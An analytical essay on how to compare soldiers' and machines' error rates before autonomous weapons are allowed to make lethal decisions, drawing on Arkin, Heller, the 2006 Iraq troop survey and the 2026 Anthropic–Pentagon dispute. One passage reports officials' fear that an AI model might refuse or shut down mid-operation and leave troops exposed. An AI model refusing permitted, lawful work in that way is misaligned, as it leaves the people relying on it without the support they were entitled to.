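# Comparing human and machine error rates before delegating lethal decisions

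## What is compared, and why a machine's own error rate is not enough

Since the early 1980s, about 40 militaries have fielded some weapons that pick out and attack targets without a person approving each shot, such as ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on such weapons, gave Schneider this account in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A central dispute about military artificial intelligence (AI) is whether militaries should let machines make more of these decisions, including decisions to attack people. Much of the dispute is about mistakes. Both a machine and a frightened, tired or badly informed soldier may attack the wrong target, and a military choosing between them would like to know which does so more often.

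Two figures from the Iraq war show how hard it is to compare human and machine error rates. In a 2006 survey, about 10% of US soldiers and Marines reported hitting or kicking a civilian, or damaging property, when they had no need to, according to Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. In 2003 the Patriot, a US air defence system that can fire with little human involvement, brought down friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements, or 18%, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). These figures can't show whether the machine did worse than the people, because the first is a share of troops surveyed and the second is a share of engagements.

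The 10% is a share of people, so a Marine who kicked one civilian in a whole tour counts the same as one who did it every week. The acts were also deliberate, self-reported and much less serious than killing. The 18% is a share of the occasions when the Patriot fired a missile, so it omits every friendly aircraft that crossed the radar unharmed. It is based on two events, and one more would have made it 27%, one fewer 9%. People were also operating the Patriot, so the figure does not separate the machine's errors from theirs.

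### The terms of the comparison

Delegation means giving a machine the authority to make a specified decision without a person approving each case. A Patriot crew can delegate by switching the system from semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise every launch, to automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Horowitz's example is a drone that flies to an area, runs each object it detects through an image classifier trained on Russian tanks, and destroys the first one that matches. This definition is close to the US Defense Department's, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) take as the model of the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It is broad enough that it can cover weapons without any AI, weapons that an operator is watching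 and can override, and even landmines. In 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that adds loss of life as a condition. Lundgren and Wood find that too broad as well, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

The category is so wide that an error rate for "autonomous weapons" in general would average landmines with missile interceptors and describe neither. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, make the same complaint about debates on military AI as a whole. They argue that critics and defenders should name the system they mean, because a criticism of one system often does not apply to another.

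A decision support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person authorises the attack. MetaConstellation, made by the US company Palantir, belongs to this broad family. According to Wood and colleagues, it combines satellite, radar and other data, detects objects such as vehicles, and can alert users when conditions they have set are met. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains that an attack can follow at once when an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, whereas a decision support system's mistake causes harm only if somebody acts on it. The software's error rate is therefore a rate of bad recommendations. How many of them lead to bad attacks depends on how many the people in charge reject, which may be few if they have stopped checking.

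There are two kinds of error. A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object that the force should not have attacked, as when an air defence crew shoots down an airliner. A missed threat is a failure to engage a real attacker, as when the same crew lets a missile reach the airfield it is guarding. Neither error rate means much without the other, because a crew that switches its launchers off will avoid all wrongful engagements but miss every threat.

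Exposure is the number of occasions on which an error could have happened, and it is the denominator of an error rate. If soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly fired on three cars last month, their error rate was 10% if 30 cars came through and 0.1% if 3,000 did. The human baseline is the measured error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions. To measure one for an air defence computer, testers could give trained crews and the computer the same 500 recorded radar tracks and the same time to decide, then score both. The Iraq survey doesn't provide a baseline for the Patriot, because kicking a civilian is a different kind of error from confusing a bomber with a missile.

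Which attacks count as wrongful depends largely on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting, or at their homes. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Horowitz points out that commanders and operators owe both duties whatever the weapon. A low rate of misidentification, meaning mistaking a civilian, friendly or neutral object for a lawful target, does not show whether attacks are proportionate. A drone that correctly recognises a tank parked beside a full school bus has made no identification error, yet the strike may be illegal. In another strike, civilians may die although nobody has broken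 the law.

### Absolute and comparative standards

An absolute standard limits the machine's errors to a fixed share of its attacks, such as 2%. A comparative standard requires the machine to err less often than the people it would replace. The absolute standard is simpler to write into a contract or regulation because testers can apply it to the machine alone.

Suppose a drone hits the wrong vehicle in 2% of its strikes, or 20 times in 1,000. If the crews who do the job now have an error rate of 5%, they would hit 50 wrong vehicles in the same number of strikes, so using the drone would spare 30. If their error rate is 0.5%, they would hit five, so using the drone would add 15. A maximum allowed error rate of 2% would permit the drone in both cases, even though it would quadruple the number of wrong vehicles hit in the second. A maximum of 1% would rule the drone out in both cases, even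 though the crews make more errors than the drone in the first.

Comparing error rates can also mislead, partly because machines may change how often a force attacks. Suppose drones are cheap enough that the force makes 5,000 strikes where crews would have made 1,000. If the drones hit the wrong vehicle in 2% of strikes and the crews in 5%, the drones would hit 100 wrong vehicles and the crews 50, so the drones would make twice as many errors despite their lower error rate.

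A poor human baseline causes a different problem, because a machine can improve on it and still make too many errors. Suppose 20% of the cars that soldiers at a checkpoint fire on turn out to be harmless, and a machine would reduce this to 15%. About one in seven of the cars the machine fired on would still carry people who should not have been shot. Either error rate should lead a commander to move the checkpoint, retrain the soldiers or change the rules for opening fire. Outperforming the soldiers is a strong reason to use the machine only if the sole alternative is to leave the soldiers as they are. The alternative against which a machine is judged is called the comparator. It could be unaided soldiers, soldiers with better equipment, or holding fire.

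The choice of comparator can decide the result before anyone measures anything. Horowitz would call an autonomous weapon ready when it is "as good as or better than existing weapon systems", which compares it with other weapons. Horowitz adds that today's guided munitions look far better than the area bombing of the Second World War, but almost any guided weapon would pass if area bombing were the standard. In the same interview, Schneider likened the choice to one between a Waymo driverless taxi and a human driver, and used a sleep-deprived operator on a fifth cigarette as the human example. Horowitz agreed that a system which hit a specific target more effectively than such a person seemed the better weapon, provided that a human remained responsible for its use. That may be right, but a rested crew with a good sensor would be harder to outperform.

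### Arkin's case for machines that behave better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, did much to shape the comparative argument. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, pointed readers to a 117-page technical report in which Arkin proposed a design for a robot that would use lethal force ethically. In his 2010 article, which quotes the Iraq survey, Arkin claims that machines can come to behave more ethically than soldiers do. He does not expect a machine to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield", but he argues that even an imperfect one that behaved better than soldiers would reduce civilian deaths and damage.

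Arkin first uses the survey to show that trained troops from a professional force mistreat civilians, and that those with high levels of anger or heavy combat experience were nearly twice as likely to mistreat them. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to follow the laws of war amid the horror of battle.

A machine might do better than a soldier for several reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so when it is unsure of a target it can hold fire and risk being destroyed, whereas a soldier might shoot first. It can act without fear, and without the anger that the survey links to abuse. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to bend new information to fit existing beliefs, which Arkin cites as a likely factor in the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than human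 eyes and ears, and to combine information from many sources faster than people can. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence alone might restrain them.

Arkin labels these claims as forecasts. He writes that it is "too early to tell" whether the work will succeed, and his list of unsolved problems includes software that can tell fighters from civilians, a way of turning treaties into rules a machine can apply, and a clear assignment of responsibility. An error rate for a lethal machine would mostly measure how well it handles the first of these. Arkin therefore offers evidence about human conduct, but for machines he offers a research programme.

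The evidence and the programme also concern different kinds of failure. Anger, revenge and contempt lead soldiers to harm people they often know are civilians. A machine without anger would not do that, but it could still mistake a farmer with a shovel for a fighter with a rifle. Arkin borrows a list of twelve reasons why people kill civilians in war, including genocidal thinking, revenge, profit and recklessness, and calls such thinking alien to artificial intelligence. But the list also includes killing through error or accident, which machines can do too. Several other reasons, such as punishing a population to force its compliance, are often policies that commanders order, and a robot's lack of anger does little to protect civilians when the person activating it has chosen them as targets.

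Arkin's article also discusses the opposite error, failing to fire at an enemy. It cites an American study from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men interviewed had fired at enemy positions, though 80% had had the chance. Historians have disputed that study's methods for decades. If its figures are right, soldiers make this error very often, and a machine that always fired when its rules allowed would make it far less. But some of the reluctance that lets enemies escape presumably also spares civilians, so a comparison that credited the machine with firing at more enemies would also have to count against it the civilians whom a reluctant soldier would have spared.

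### "Not reliable enough": Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

The most prominent recent claim about machine reliability in weapons took the absolute form. Anthropic had supplied its AI model Claude to the US military for classified work. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, "are simply not reliable enough" for such weapons.

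The statement gives no error rate and no threshold at which the systems would become reliable enough. Its objection is not permanent, since Amodei allows that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence. He also offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The statement does compare the weapons with soldiers, saying that without proper oversight they cannot be trusted to show the judgment that "our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". Arkin had concluded that members of the same armed forces could not be expected to keep to the law. Neither view provides a human baseline, because Arkin's rests on a survey of misconduct and Amodei cites no measurement. A second company statement, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, warned of danger to American troops as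 well as to civilians, which covers both missed threats and wrongful engagements.

In its first answers, the Pentagon said little about reliability. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (ClickOrlando, 2026). *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that he also said the military would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. This is an argument about who decides, and it would be just as strong or weak if Claude made no errors.

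When Pentagon officials did talk about reliability, they feared a different failure than Anthropic did, one closer to a missed threat. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said he had asked what would happen if "some refusal happened" in the middle of a fight and left American forces exposed (Fortune, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and the company sued. A judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's designation by two votes to one, and the majority cited the danger of over-constrained models shutting down during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, 17 former officials asked the full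 appeals court to rehear the case, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). Morse thought in November that it probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

Michael also argued for autonomous weapons by comparing them with human operators, in a podcast interview summarised in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In one example, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might be unable to make out the target by eye, but an autonomous interceptor would carry little risk, he argued, because it would be working in space against something on its way to attack. In another, a laser could shoot down drones over a base while the soldiers slept. A machine could be quite unreliable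 by most standards and still be the better choice in these examples, because the human alternative is close to useless in both and, in the missile example, there is hardly anything else to hit by mistake.

Amodei's claim and Michael's examples can therefore both be true. A model may be too unreliable to run weapons in general and still beat a person at intercepting a missile in space. Michael says Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, and that he rejected this approach because nobody could list every use the military might want over the next 20 years. (Anthropic disputes parts of his account.) But the model has an advantage in the missile case because a human operator would have only 90 seconds to act and the sky is empty. That doesn't justify a general permission that would also cover a city street, where the operator may have time to look and many civilians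 are nearby.

Horowitz agreed with Anthropic that large language models such as Claude were not ready for autonomous weapons, and added that the Pentagon had not been trying to use them that way. Horowitz also doubted that such a weapon would pass the department's own review. Part of the difficulty is that evaluators still have to work out how to test a language model for a use in which its errors kill people. Until they do, there is no machine error rate to compare with a maximum acceptable rate or a human crew's.

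## Choosing the human standard of comparison

A military with a reliable estimate of a machine's error rate would still have to choose which people to compare it with. A machine is more likely to outperform an exhausted crew than a rested one.

A recent comparison of tank gunners with software shows how much the choice of human standard matters. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), the retired general Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, cite John Murray, a former head of the US Army's Futures Command. Murray observed that a soldier could qualify as an Army tank gunner by telling friend from foe on 80% of a set of vehicle flash cards, while experimental algorithms were reaching about 98.8% on recognition tasks. Wesley and Poynton ask why human action should be the safety standard if a person is right four times out of five and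 a machine 99 times out of 100.

But 80% was a pass mark, the score at which the Army considered a soldier capable of manning the gun, according to Murray in Warrior Maven's *Warfare Commander Says AI Will Dominate Future Hyperactive Battlefield*. Some gunners presumably scored well above it, so the comparison is between the weakest gunner the Army would accept and software that was doing well in trials. Neither account shows that the soldiers and the algorithms looked at the same pictures. A gunner in a real tank also has a commander to consult, and can sometimes wait for a vehicle to turn if unsure what it is.

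### Six possible comparators

One possible standard is an idealised soldier who sees clearly, knows the law, controls fear and fires only when the law allows it. The law aims at this conduct, since the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters still applies when a soldier is tired. But nobody can measure such a soldier's error rate, and a military that held machines to this standard would reject an imperfect machine even if it killed fewer civilians than any of the military's existing units.

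The average soldier is a better guide to what will happen if the military doesn't buy the machine, but an average can hide a wide spread. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller cites an Army study of 2,000 soldiers who shot at targets in simulated combat. The top grade went to 7% of them and the next grade to 31%, while 25% fell short of the lowest, which requires 23 hits on 40 targets. A machine that hit 28 of the 40 would score higher than the bottom quarter of these soldiers and lower than the top 38%.

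Comparing the machine with the best-trained crew helps a military decide whether to spend its money on training rather than on the machine. If a year of exercises would make ordinary crews as good as the best, those improved crews are the real alternative to the machine. However, training does not remove every source of error. Heller describes an experiment in which naval air defence officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios, and the experienced officers showed the same biases as the trainees.

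A tired crew under fire may be the closest match to the people who would make the decision in a war. Wesley and Poynton describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to respond. A fair test would put the machine in equally difficult conditions, with smoke, jamming and a damaged sensor. Fatigue also depends partly on staffing, so a commander who can add a second shift should compare the machine with a crew that has had some sleep.

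An autonomous weapon's software could instead advise a crew that decides whether to fire. If the autonomous weapon makes fewer errors than an unaided crew, the improvement may come entirely from better sensors and software, not from delegating the decision. A crew with a decision aid has those too, so any remaining difference in error rates comes from removing the human decision. This comparison is of little use when an attack leaves the crew no time to think about the advice.

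The last possible standard of comparison is not firing at all. A machine may be less likely than a soldier to attack a harmless truck, but if there is time for someone to take a closer look, neither should attack before then. At an airfield under missile attack, however, holding fire may lead to many deaths.

### One air defence computer against all six

Suppose a military tests an air defence computer on recordings of 1,000 harmless aircraft and 100 attackers. The computer would have shot down eight of the harmless aircraft and missed five of the attackers. The table uses invented figures to compare the computer with the six alternatives.

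| Alternative | Harmless aircraft shot down (of 1,000) | Attackers missed (of 100) | How the computer compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised crew | 0 | 0 | Worse on both |
| Best-trained crew, rested | 4 | 3 | Worse on both |
| Average crew, rested | 12 | 9 | Better on both |
| Tired crew under fire | 30 | 20 | Much better on both |
| Average crew advised by the computer | 5 | 7 | Three more wrongful engagements, two fewer missed threats |
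| Holding fire | 0 | 100 | Eight more wrongful engagements, 95 fewer missed threats |

The computer's eight wrongful engagements are nearly three-quarters fewer than 30 but twice as many as four, so a manufacturer and an opponent could both truthfully cite them. If the military can give crews the computer's advice, the choice is even harder, because it depends on how much worse it is to shoot down an airliner than to let an attacker through.

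Even one crew's error rate depends on the order in which it sees the evidence. In experiments that Heller describes, Patriot operators watched aircraft appear one at a time and behave partly like friends and partly like enemies. The operators made more mistakes when the misleading behaviour came early, because they kept their first impression despite the better evidence that followed, which psychologists call anchoring. A tester could therefore make the crews look worse, and the computer better by comparison, by choosing recordings in which the misleading signs come first.

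### Heller's case against the imaginary soldier

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons have been using the idealised soldier without admitting it. When they predict that machines will never obey IHL as well as people do, they have in mind someone who perceives accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger out of the decision. Heller replies that no such person exists, and that real soldiers are so unreliable that machines will in time comply with the law better than they do. (The same article also answers objections about dignity and accountability, which do not depend on error rates.)

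Heller takes a test case from the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. Human Rights Watch argues that a soldier would understand her fear and the children's game, whereas a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller answers that the machine only has to recognise an object if the guns look like toys, or understand speech if the mother shouts a word such as "toy". Heller concedes that a human would interpret the scene better if the guns look real and her words are unclear.

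Heller then replaces the soldier with a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and has recently seen a close friend killed. The boys are fifteen, and fighting surrounds them all. To spare the boys, the recruit must see that the mother is afraid and not angry, see that the boys are playing, conclude that they are no threat, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. Heller thinks the recruit is very likely to get one of these wrong.

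That fairly corrects an argument that assumed a perfect soldier. But Heller replaces the best imaginable human with one of the worst without making the machine's task equally hard. The noise that confuses the recruit could also keep a microphone from picking up the mother's voice, and a fifteen-year-old with a realistic rifle is a harder case for software too.

### Does it follow that machines will do better?

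Most of Heller's evidence concerns cognitive biases. In laboratory experiments, police officers needed less certainty that a man was armed before shooting him if he was Black, and people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Heller also discusses fatigue, limited attention, noise, heat and time pressure. Fear and anger distort decisions further, and members of a close-knit group under threat tend to suppress their doubts. Attempts to train people out of such errors have mostly had disappointing results. A US Army review concluded that the usual remedies take time that soldiers in combat may not have.

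All this suggests that the human baseline is worse than critics assume, but it doesn't show how often a machine would fail. Machines have a clear advantage on some of these limits because they don't get tired, frightened or angry. Other limits could appear in machines in a different form. Software trained on pictures in which most men in robes carried rifles might also need less evidence to classify a man in robes as armed. Machines won't bully a doubter into silence, as a group of people might, but if they all run the same program, there may be no disagreement to reveal a mistake.

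One of Heller's own examples, from the American research institute RAND Corporation, shows how a human bias can persist in software. A commander is hunting three enemy officials, and a decision support system indicates that they are probably travelling in a white Jeep with a black roof. The commander learns of three men in such a Jeep and sends a drone to destroy it, killing civilians. The commander never asked how common these cars were, and most cars in the area fit the description. An autonomous drone with the same description and no information about local traffic would have made the same mistake.

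Heller's figures for machines come from easier settings than combat. One Chinese system sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with about 95% accuracy. PatScan, a security product, recognises certain types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Suppose a detector flagged 95% of armed people and 5% of unarmed ones. If 1,000 unarmed villagers and ten gunmen walked past, it would flag about 50 villagers and nine or ten gunmen, so about five in six of the people it flagged would be unarmed. Heller may be right that better machines are only a matter of time for many tasks, but that is a forecast, whereas the case against soldiers rests on experiments.

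Removing anger does not rule out deliberate killing on orders either. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that systematic violence has been a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide.

Heller would have the military certify that an autonomous weapon can complete the mission "at least as well as human soldiers" before using it in battle. This comparative standard is sensible, but Heller does not specify which soldiers. By Heller's own account, a rested soldier and one who has been awake for 36 hours would set very different standards.

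### The truck and the grass-cutters

Heller and the political scientist Lena Trabucco acknowledge in their Fletcher Forum article *Beyond the Ban* that systematic comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons is "completely absent" from the legal debate. They propose that researchers break each legal duty into the mental tasks it requires, measure how well machines and soldiers now perform them, estimate how much both could improve, and identify the situations in which one would outperform the other.

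They illustrate this with two scenarios. In one, a civilian truck carrying building supplies is parked where enemy forces are operating. To spare it, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle rather than a gun emplacement, a truck rather than a tank, civilian rather than military, and loaded with building supplies rather than ammunition. Each of these tasks is harder than the one before. The load, for example, may be under a tarpaulin.

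In the other scenario, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker must recognise their clothes as civilian, avoid mistaking anything they wear for a fighters' emblem, see that they are cutting grass and not digging in, and tell a sickle from a rifle. American soldiers in Afghanistan failed to make these distinctions. They expected an attack because there had been others nearby, took the women for men because they were carrying the grass in their headscarves, and mistook the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen.

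Splitting the decision into tasks shows how small errors add up. If a machine got each of the four tasks right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only about 81% of the time. Not every error would lead to an attack, but a high score for recognising rifles does not show that the machine can make the whole decision reliably.

However, nobody in either scenario is a lawful target, so a machine that never fired would score perfectly. A proper test would also include the same truck loaded with ammunition, and fighters with rifles in the same field.

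Trabucco and Heller expect machines to outperform soldiers eventually in at least some situations, though they call their analysis "impressionistic" and accept that machine judgment still lags behind human judgment. As evidence of human error, they cite the 1991 Gulf War, when friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles destroyed. This figure is a share of losses rather than an error rate, so it would have been lower if Iraqi gunners had destroyed more American vehicles, even with the same number of mistakes by American crews.

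They also suggest letting machines attack only categories that are unquestionably lawful targets. A machine allowed to attack only tanks can still mistake a tractor for a tank, so this restriction would not come as close to guaranteeing compliance with the rule of distinction as they say. But it would keep the machine from making the decisions it is worst at, and a military could give soldiers the same narrow orders for the comparison.

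### Comparing people with people

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues for comparing the reliability of people using autonomous weapons with that of people using conventional ones, rather than comparing a machine directly with a person. His reason is that people choose where to send an autonomous weapon, maintain it and prepare it for the mission. In his view, the comparison should also be for a particular task and a particular user.

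In Wood's first example, how often a rifle jams depends on whether it is in a forest, a swamp or a sandy desert, and on whether the person carrying it cleans out the sand. It may work more reliably for a trained marine in a desert than for a novice in a laboratory. The reliability of an anti-radiation missile also depends on its surroundings and its users. The missile homes in on the strongest source of radio waves in its search area and generally cannot tell a military radar from a civilian one. A crew that fires it at an isolated radar station may have an excellent record, while a crew that fires it near a civilian airport may destroy the wrong thing even though the missile works as designed.

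Wood blames mistakes like the airport case on negligent users, not on an unreliable missile. That may be fair, but a comparison of error rates has to count the destroyed civilian radar either way. If crews often misjudge where they can safely use a weapon, that is a drawback of adopting it.

Testers can take Wood's approach too far. If they count every storm, street and crew as a separate case, no case will have enough trials to yield an error rate. They have to group similar conditions, such as desert operations in daylight by crews with six months' training, and accept some differences within each group. They still need to test the machine alone, because a team's results won't show whether the software or the crew caused its mistakes.

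### Ramos's mistake on the ridge

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

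Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues against letting machines make such decisions, although this case might seem to support Heller. He accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but wants it to inform the person in command, not replace them. He writes that lethal autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell which.

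The incident is a reason to compare autonomous weapons with a crew that has a decision aid, but it can't show that such a crew would outperform an autonomous weapon. All the information Ramos had supported the same conclusion, so software with only those reports would have had no contradiction to flag. It would have needed more information, such as the exact positions of the other Rangers, which an autonomous weapon could also have used.

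Ramos also argues that AI computes probabilities without understanding what it sees. This is a reason to expect trouble in unfamiliar situations, but how a system reaches an answer does not determine how often the answer is wrong. Ramos understood what was at stake on the ridge and still got it wrong. Heller concedes that people are better at recognising that children with realistic guns are playing, so he and Ramos are not far apart on the hardest scenes. They disagree about how often decisions in war depend on reading such scenes, and how often exhausted soldiers read them correctly. Both could be measured, at least in exercises.

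Some evidence suggests that clutter matters. According to ExecutiveGov, Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the US 4th Infantry Division, said that an AI target-recognition system performed well on single targets and that future tests would cover several at once. Good results on one tank in a field may therefore not carry over to a crowded street, though this doesn't show that machines will never perform well there.

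The distinction between air and ground targets is less reliable. The Patriot's mistakes in 2003, which killed three coalition aircrew, involved air targets, as did the American attack on an Iranian airliner in 1988. Some ground targets are fairly simple, such as Wood's example of a purely military trench that an autonomous weapon may attack only within a narrow area and for a short time. It matters more whether anything nearby could be mistaken for a target and how much time there is to check.

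### Writing the comparator down

The study of driverless cars that Wesley and Poynton cite offers a model. It compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles with matched human benchmarks. Militaries have no comparable record of lethal decisions, so they would have to create most of their benchmarks in tests and exercises.

*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, says developers should explain how they measured human performance and whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, calls for reporting the statistical uncertainty in the human score and any important differences between the human's test and the AI's. For weapons, these details would also help establish where a system can be trusted and when it is most likely to fail, which *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible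 Innovation, says certification should show before a contract is awarded.

For the air defence computer, a military could write the following specification before anyone sees the results. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether to fire at each aircraft approaching an airfield. Testers count wrongful engagements and missed threats separately. |
| Setting | Recorded and live approaches near a civilian air route, with friendly aircraft returning and jamming in a third of the trials. |
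| People | Thirty crews, chosen at random from units about to deploy. Ten use the present system, ten use it with the computer's advice, and ten set up and supervise the computer in automatic mode. |
| Equipment | The same radar, radios and identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. |
| Fatigue | Every crew does one session rested and another after 18 hours awake, in varying order. Testers report the two sessions separately. |
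| Time available | Sixty seconds from first detection in half the trials and five minutes in the rest, for all three groups. |

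## Measuring human error: misconduct surveys, stress experiments and mistaken strikes

Until militaries run tests like the one specified above, most evidence about human error in war will come from surveys of troops, laboratory experiments and investigations of attacks that hit the wrong people. These sources cover different kinds of failure. In misconduct surveys, troops report things they did on purpose. Experiments mostly measure how people misjudge threats within a second or two. Investigations of mistaken strikes often find that several people, none of them angry or malicious, acted on a false belief about who was on the ground. A machine might prevent one kind of failure but not another, so a military considering delegation needs to know how common each kind is.

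### The 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq

The fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, a small group of Army specialists, conducted the survey that Arkin relied on. The commanding general in Iraq had asked for the study, and the team carried it out between 28 August and 3 October 2006 (Department of Defense, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings*, 2008). The study focused on the troops' mental health, but this was also the first of these teams to ask about ethics. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines (Harben, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, 2007). Officials said they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat (Jelinek, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*, 2007).

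That choice makes the survey a poor guide to the whole US force, much of which saw less fighting. It better represents the troops in the most violent areas, whom a ground combat robot would be most likely to replace.

Many of the troops held views that conflicted with their own rules. Human Rights First, an advocacy group in New York, listed the main answers. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% of each group thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Among soldiers, 41% supported torture to save a comrade's life, as did 44% of Marines. About a quarter of each group said they would risk their own safety to help a non-combatant in danger.

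According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said that the troops who had such thoughts had not gone on to mistreat anyone. That is hard to accept, since about 10% of the troops in Harben's summary admitted to mistreating civilians or their property.

A later tabulation gives higher figures for the soldiers alone. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that, of 1,320 soldiers, 13% had damaged property unnecessarily, 6% had hit or kicked a non-combatant, and 37% had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces. In addition, 11% said that members of their unit modified the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) to get a mission done, and 6% said that members ignored them.

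The two accounts conflict. If 13% of the soldiers (173 people) and 10% of everyone surveyed (177 people) admitted to either kind of mistreatment, only about four of the 447 Marines did. The figures for reporting a comrade also differ. Human Rights First and Jelinek say that 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, but Warner and colleagues give 44% for the soldiers. The wording of the question also matters, because in their table only 36% would report a comrade for "mistreatment", a milder offence. A writer could therefore cite 10% or 13% as a human baseline for misconduct, and 36%, 44% or 55% as evidence that troops cover for each other, all from the same survey.

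All these figures count people, not errors. In the version of the questionnaire that Warner and colleagues used, soldiers reported how often each act had happened, from never to five times or more, but the published tables combine all answers other than never. The tables also don't show how many civilians each soldier met, so nobody can turn the shares into errors per encounter, let alone per decision to fire.

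The survey asked troops whether they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person, but the published figures do not include respondents' own unlawful killings. The questions about damage and blows covered only acts committed "when it was not necessary", and soldiers judged for themselves what was necessary. A soldier who smashed a door because he thought the search required it would not appear in the figures, even if the family living there thought it unnecessary.

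The survey is also hard to use as an argument for autonomous weapons. Soldiers break furniture and kick people while searching houses, guarding prisoners and running checkpoints, and a force with armed drones would still need soldiers for those jobs. Drones would remove only the misconduct that occurs when soldiers decide whether to fire, which the survey did not measure separately.

### One brigade before and after ethics training

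Soldiers in the next survey, in 2007, admitted to much the same behaviour as those in 2006. The general in charge of one division in Iraq then ordered ethics training for everyone under his command, and Warner and colleagues studied its effects in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

The training took 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until every soldier had been trained. Each group watched short scenes from war films and discussed them with the leader who would be giving them orders the next day. In a scene from *Platoon*, soldiers search a village just after a fight and take out their rage on the villagers. In one from *Black Hawk Down*, soldiers have to work out whether a child is a fighter. The leaders also explained the current rules of engagement and what to do on seeing a comrade break them.

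The researchers had answers from 397 soldiers in the brigade who took part in the 2007 survey that August, before the training. About three months after the training ended, they chose 500 soldiers from the same brigade at random, and 421 agreed to fill in an anonymous questionnaire. The table gives the main results.

| Soldiers who | Before training (of 397) | After training (of 421) |
|---|---|---|
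| had insulted or cursed non-combatants | 118 (29.7%) | 87 (20.7%) |
| had damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 54 (13.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 24 (6.1%) | 14 (3.3%) |
| had seen a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 34 (8.6%) | 12 (2.9%) |
| would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent person | 165 (41.6%) | 271 (64.4%) |
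| would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 154 (38.8%) | 115 (27.3%) |

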